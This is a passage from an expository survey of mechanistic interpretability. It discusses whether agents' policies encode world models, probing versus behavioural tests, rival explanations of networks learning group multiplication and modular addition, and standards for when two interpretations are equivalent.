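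The extension to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings shows that an optimal agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the bets have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will still visit the right state often enough. The only skill it needs is choosing the likelier bet at the start. Because the goals refer to the real states of the environment, the agent can achieve one without knowing it.

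The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks alike could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is mathematically correct, but it shows how much of the "world model" comes from the choice of goals.

### Is the model inside the agent?

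Richens and colleagues say that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy", meaning in the actions the agent chooses for every history and goal. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their title suggests something stronger, but it is still an open question whether anything in the agent represents the probabilities.

An agent could handle the bets about the sticky door with a stored list: turn right for $r$ up to 2, turn left for $r$ from 3 to 10. We can work out from this list that the door opens on about 30% of pushes, but no part of the agent stands for that probability, and no later step takes it as an input. The list carries information about the door, and the agent uses it. But as with the mousetrap's trigger, we can explain everything the agent does without saying that any part of it represents a probability.

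There is a good argument for expecting an internal model in agents that really are general, but it goes beyond the theorem. The number of goals grows so fast with depth that no real agent could be a list of choices, one for each goal. A capable agent must therefore compress its knowledge somehow, and storing the transition probabilities is an efficient way to do so. But the proof uses only a small part of the full set of goals, and in Cifuentes's version the number of bets needed for each probability grows only in proportion to $n$. A list of that length is easy to store. So as the theorem comes to require less of the agent, it becomes weaker evidence about what is inside the agent.

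Richens and colleagues also object to the internal methods, in which researchers edit, for example, an Othello board in a network's activations and look for behaviour that adapts correctly to the edit. They argue that an agent that adapts correctly to interventions must already have a causal world model, so assuming such behaviour to prove that there is a model would be circular. The objection is right if researchers merely assume that the agent adapts, but in the Othello experiments they measured it, and the predictions could easily have failed to match the edited board.

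The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works, so people can accept it whether or not they think that brains and networks compute. For the same reason, it can't identify a representation's vehicle. To find the vehicle, a researcher has to examine the agent's internals, and that raises the questions about simple functions and fair interventions again.

### Why tests of behaviour and tests of internals can disagree

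A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table. It would pass any test of its predictions, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game, so they define world models by internal states. They contrast their approach with work that looks at performance, citing *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, as one example.

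The opposite disagreement can also occur, when an agent has an accurate model of its environment but plans badly with it. Its regret would then exceed the bound, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about what the agent knows, although a probe might find the model easily. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The outcome of a behavioural test also depends on how demanding it is. The Othello network's 0.01% error rate concerns only its top prediction, so in a position with eight legal moves, a network that identifies just one of them passes. A harder test would require all eight. A still harder one would require the same predictions whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move. A network that computes the legal moves purely from the board would pass this last test, while one that relies partly on shortcuts might not.

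Internal tests can be lenient in a similar way. A probe that gets 99.6% of squares right would get all 64 squares of a board right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure may be higher, because the errors probably cluster in difficult positions. Even so, a network could pass the usual probing test and still have at least one square wrong in a fair number of positions. If that square affects whether a move is legal, a strict test of behaviour will find a mistake despite the probe's high average accuracy.

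Suppose a board can be read from a network's activations and editing it changes the network's moves, but the network makes different predictions for the same position when it is reached in two different ways. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the network can still have a causal world model that explains part of its behaviour. Someone who requires a world model to determine all the predictions would say that it has none. Both could agree about every activation and every move. But the claim that the network predicts moves by using the board would be false for at least some positions, because the same board leads to different predictions.

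## Which claims survive a change of theory

In 2023 two research groups trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published different accounts of how it worked. Cases like this help show which claims depend on a theory, because they give different descriptions of the same networks.

### Two theories of one network

A permutation is a way of rearranging things, such as swapping the first two of three books on a shelf. Three books have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as some single permutation. The six form a *group*, a set of operations that combine in this way and can all be undone. The networks received two members of a group and had to output the combined one. Most of the experiments used the 120 permutations of five things, but three books are enough to explain both theories.

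We can picture the three places on the shelf as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Three of the permutations rotate the triangle (by 0°, 120° or 240°), and the other three flip it over. A 2×2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined movement. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. We will call it a *matrix representation*, to avoid confusion with states that stand for something. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The 2×2 matrices are irreducible, and so is the *sign*, which is 1 for the rotations and −1 for the flips.

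Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns its inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ this score:

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace (tr) adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged and has the largest trace.

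Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different method. The permutations that leave the third book in place form a smaller group. Its *cosets* sort the six permutations by where they send the third book. Two send it to first place, two send it to second place, and two leave it in third.

A neuron can use cosets to check whether the third book ends up first. This happens exactly when the place to which the first permutation moves the book is the place from which the second permutation fills first place. Suppose the neuron adds one number from each column:

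| Place | The first permutation moves the third book here | The second permutation moves the book here to first place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |

The sum is zero only when the two places agree. The neuron fires if the sum is positive, and a partner neuron with the opposite signs fires if the sum is negative. When either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that puts the third book first. With neurons like these for all nine pairs of places, the network can score an answer by how many books it puts in the right place.

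| Possible answer | How many there are | Trace | Books in the right place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, with the right sign | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the wrong sign | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is always the trace plus one, so the right answer leads by the same margins under both methods. In this example, nobody could use the network's outputs to tell the methods apart.

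### What the rival accounts kept

In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two irreducible matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss (its measure of error) by 70%. They also reported extracting the product matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer.

Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They examined 128 networks trained on permutations of five things and 100 trained on permutations of six. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Under the coset theory, neurons work in pairs because each one outputs zero for negative sums. Replacing their activation function with the absolute value should therefore help, since a single neuron could then respond to both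 positive and negative sums. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. It is hard to see why the change would help a network that multiplies matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of observations. In the example, the 2×2 matrices always move a corner of the triangle to a corner. Take a corner $\mathbf{b}$, apply the permutation $g$, and measure how far the result lies along some direction $\mathbf{a}$:

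$$f(g) = \mathbf{a}^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b}$$

This number is a weighted sum of the entries of one matrix representation, as the first theory requires. It also depends only on where the corner lands, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, as the second theory requires. If $\mathbf{a}$ is parallel to a side of the triangle, this gives the numbers 1, 0 and −1 in the neuron above, apart from their scale. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form, with $\mathbf{b}$ belonging to a set of vectors that the matrices permute.

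Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation of the group of permutations of five things much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while a circuit for the other needs at least 100.

To compare the theories, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. They tested 100 networks. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. With the new explanation, it was nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest, many of which turned out not to fit the new explanation. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may set the minimum too low. Passing causal tests was also weak evidence for an explanation, because when Wu and colleagues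 repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that couldn't fit the coset explanation, the results still favored that explanation.

All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties, including those their own explanation didn't fit. These findings are about numbers in the network, so they didn't depend on which algorithm was right. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since derived the first property from the mathematics of training. The proof covers a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, trained on every pair of group members. In an idealised version of training, each neuron ends up, with probability one, using a single irreducible matrix representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's weights also take the form $\mathbf{a}^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b}$,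 but the theorem doesn't require $\mathbf{b}$ to be anything like a corner, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

The claim that didn't survive is that the network multiplies matrices, and its failure depends partly on how multiplication is defined. Suppose a hidden layer records, for every pair of places, whether the combined permutation moves a book from one to the other. The layer then contains a 3×3 table of zeros and ones, and weighted sums of its entries give the 2×2 matrix $\rho(ab)$, so a researcher could read the product matrix off a network made of coset neurons. This network multiplies matrices if multiplication means any process that gets from $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ to $\rho(ab)$, but not if it requires the usual steps.

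### Adding on a circle

Seven hours after eight o'clock, a twelve-hour clock shows three. Addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number is called modular addition, and it is also a group operation. We can do it by adding rotations. Each hour is 30°, so eight and seven become 240° and 210°. Their sum, 450°, is the same position as 90°, or three o'clock.

Neel Nanda and others had found that a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 works with rotations. It stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle, at several frequencies $f$, and gives each answer $c$ a score that is a sum of terms like this:

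$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every term is 1 when $c$ is right. With $f = 1$, an answer that is wrong by one still gets 0.998. With $f = 40$ it gets only −0.61, but an answer that is wrong by 17 gets 0.99. Adding the two terms gives 2 for the right answer, 0.39 for an error of one and 1.58 for an error of 17, so each frequency lowers the total for some wrong answers that the other scores almost as high as the right one. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of theirs, because a rotation is a 2×2 matrix and the sum of its diagonal is twice the cosine of its angle.

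Later researchers found networks that seemed to use another method. The first kind, nicknamed a "clock", adds the two angles, while the second, a "pizza", averages the two points on the circle. The average of the points at seven and eight o'clock lies in the direction halfway between them, which is half the sum of their angles. But the average of the points at two and eight o'clock is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so for such pairs the network has to rely on other frequencies.

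In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number modulo 6 from its remainders on division by 2 and by 3. If the remainders are 1 and 2, for example, the number is 5. Each remainder picks out a coset, here {1, 3, 5} and {2, 5}, and the answer is the number they share. A prime such as 113 has no useful exact cosets, but a neuron can still respond to what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together when we count in steps of a certain size. They found such neurons in both clocks and pizzas and in networks of up to four layers. They also proved that a network can separate right answers from wrong ones using a number of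 frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus.

The shared description does unify the networks, but it leaves out what distinguishes them. The claim that the hidden state gives the angle of the sum is true of the clock but not of the pizza, and the abstract algorithm is compatible with either. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a standard method of searching a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures. That comparison is fair if we want to know what networks trained on this task have in common, but to predict what happens when someone edits the hidden state, we need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza. In every version, the neurons respond in waves, usually of one frequency each.

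### Six months after August

Language models represent the months and the days of the week on circles in activation space, which are multi-dimensional features of the kind Engels and colleagues reported. The work on modular addition made it natural to suppose that a model computes "six months after August" by rotating August halfway around the circle of months.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The two inputs come together in the eighteenth layer at the last token of the question, but probes couldn't reliably find a circular representation of the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

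The best evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. Copying part of the state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition prompt, made it output the expected sum over 60% of the time (counting answers exactly 100 too large as correct), and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both mean September and a circle of twelve months couldn't distinguish them. The researchers used trained rotations to choose what to copy, but they trained them on each task separately, so a parasite feature is unlikely to explain why the swaps worked between tasks.

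The experiment also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the copied state still produced the right sum in 63% of cases, such as 10 + 20 = 30 for the month twenty months after October. The error was therefore often in converting the sum to a month.

In this account, the model still uses circles. It stores the sum itself on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 14 and 4 have the same position on the circle with period 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to steer the model's answers about months. They had to strengthen the signal tenfold, which suggests that other features contribute too. So the claim that the model represents months on a circle survives, but not the claim that it adds by moving around that circle.

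### Three theories of what to look for

These researchers disagreed about an algorithm after examining similar neurons. Others disagree about what a network's basic parts are.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction or linear subspace of activation space, and the position of the network's state along that direction or in that subspace gives the concept's value. A representation that arranges the months in a circle refutes the version that allows only single directions, but not the version that also allows planes. To refute the broader version, someone would have to show that a network uses a concept that no linear subspace isolates.

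Finding interpretable features supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used a language model to describe the features and measured how well the descriptions predicted when the features were active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as trained ones. A likely reason is that even a random network preserves differences between words, and a feature that is active for a single word is easy to describe. Such a feature carries information, but training hasn't given the network any use for it. Researchers should therefore test sparse autoencoders, like alignment maps, on random networks too, although the result doesn't refute the hypothesis.

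*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights instead of the activations. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025 to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Here is a layer with four weights, split in two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

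The layer maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), using only the first component. It maps (1, −1) to itself, using only the second. If these were the only kinds of input, we could say that the layer has two mechanisms and uses one at a time. But if the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each would activate both components, and splitting the matrix into its two columns would be better. The mechanisms therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

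On this theory an activation direction matters because some component reads it or writes to it, and it isn't a representation by itself, much as the mechanistic account identifies parts by what they do. The theory would be wrong about a network if every accurate decomposition needed most of its components for most inputs, or if equally good decompositions of the same weights were inconsistent with each other. Braun and colleagues first tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, which shows that it can find mechanisms but not that large networks are made of them.

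*Computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction, starts with the data. Suppose a process has two hidden states. The first produces a 0 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, and after each token the process switches state with probability 0.2. An ideal observer who starts at even odds and sees a 0 raises the probability of the first state to 0.75, then lowers it to 0.65 because the process may have switched. The probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states are its *belief state*. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points reached by different sequences can form a fractal.

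In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from such processes and found that a linear map could recover the predicted pattern from the residual stream. The theory also applies when the next token doesn't reveal the belief state. Suppose a process produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor has to remember the first to predict the third. For a process like this, Shai and colleagues found that the belief states were spread over several layers.

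On this theory, a representation is a state that a linear map takes to the right belief. The theory predicts the geometry before anyone examines the network, so it is more open to refutation than a search for features that people can describe. A network that predicted almost perfectly would count against the theory if no linear map could recover the belief states from it. Modular addition seems to be a difficult case. An ideal observer who knows both numbers modulo 113 is certain of one of 113 possible answers, and representing these certainties as belief states takes 112 dimensions. A network that encodes the sum only in five frequencies has just ten.

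The geometry also does not determine an algorithm. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues argued that a transformer's attention, which handles earlier tokens in parallel, can carry out only a constrained version of the ideal update in a single layer. The geometry does not settle what a state represents either. The theory treats two histories as the same whenever they lead to the same predictions, so a state could equally well be a belief about the hidden process or a summary of what comes next.

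### Deciding when two interpretations are the same

If several descriptions fit a network, they may be different theories or the same theory in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to know what the interpretations are:

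1. Take two networks that do the same task. Make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its performance, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
2. Check whether each network's hidden states resemble its own variant more closely than they resemble the other network, allowing for linear recodings.
3. Repeat this many times. If the networks share an interpretation, their own variants should win only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If their own variants always win, the score is 0.

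Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Networks with the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the programs that looked for duplicates, so the score also reflects how closely two methods are related. On sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, GPT-2 models and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Earlier analyses had found different circuits in the two families.

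The matrix and coset theories don't seem to be equivalent by Sun and Toneva's standard. In the example with the books, the trace is a sum of entries from one matrix representation, but it isn't constant on cosets. It is 2 for the permutation that moves no books and 0 for the one that swaps the first two, although both leave the third in place. So someone could build neurons that fit only the matrix theory, even though all the trained networks that Wu and colleagues examined fit both. Whether the theories count as equivalent depends on whether we consider every possible network or only those that training produces.

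As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues means that the proposal also needs a prior choice of which recodings to allow. It also requires choosing a level of detail first. Grant and colleagues, for example, treat a counting program as unchanged if it also adds 1 and subtracts it again at every step. That is sensible for most purposes, but it would be wrong for someone studying how long the program takes.

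Rosario Freytes (2026) concludes in *Architecture Before the Formula* that no standard of equivalence is best for every scientific question, although once we choose a standard, the answer is a matter of mathematics. He proves that two types of later component can be interchangeable after one earlier stage of a network but not after another, even when both stages preserve every difference between inputs. Comparing information alone would miss this difference in what later components can use. The result supports the view that a claim about what a network represents should mention what reads the state.

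### Three claims under four accounts

The table applies the accounts of computation, and the dynamical alternative, to three claims, one about the small equality network worked by hand, one about the Othello network, and one about the networks that learned modular addition. "Stays" means a supporter of the account can accept the claim as stated. "Redescribed" means they can accept the findings but would state the claim differently.

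| Claim | Semantic view | Mechanistic account | Causal abstraction | Dynamical account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hidden units represent whether the second pair match | Redescribed: content helps to fix the algorithm, so it has to come from elsewhere. If the inputs stand for lamps, the units may represent evenness. | Redescribed: the units separate matching pairs from others and the network uses the result. Calling them a representation takes a further theory. | Stays: swapping their values has the effect that the algorithm predicts, as long as researchers limit the recodings. | Redescribed: the units hold a distance that is zero when the pair match. The equations need no separate step of comparison. |
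| The Othello network represents who owns each disc | Stays: the convention that links tokens to squares gives the states a subject, and the edits show that the network uses them. | Stays, since the probes and edits assume nothing about computing. Lost if only computational states can represent and computing requires digits. | The board stays, because edits change the moves as predicted. "First update the board, then find the moves" is lost as a full account, since legal moves can appear first. | Redescribed: the board is a set of directions in the state, and pushing the state along them changes its later path. |
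| Networks add modulo 113 by combining waves of a few frequencies | The waves stay because they are measurements. That they stand for numbers is redescribed as depending on what the tokens mean. | Stays on the generic version, since any material could carry the waves. Lost as a digital computation, because the hidden values aren't digits. | The waves stay. The claim to have found *the* algorithm is lost until someone chooses a level of detail, because clocks and pizzas differ at one level and agree at another. | Stays, with an added explanation: in an idealised network, the equations of training drive each neuron to a single frequency. |
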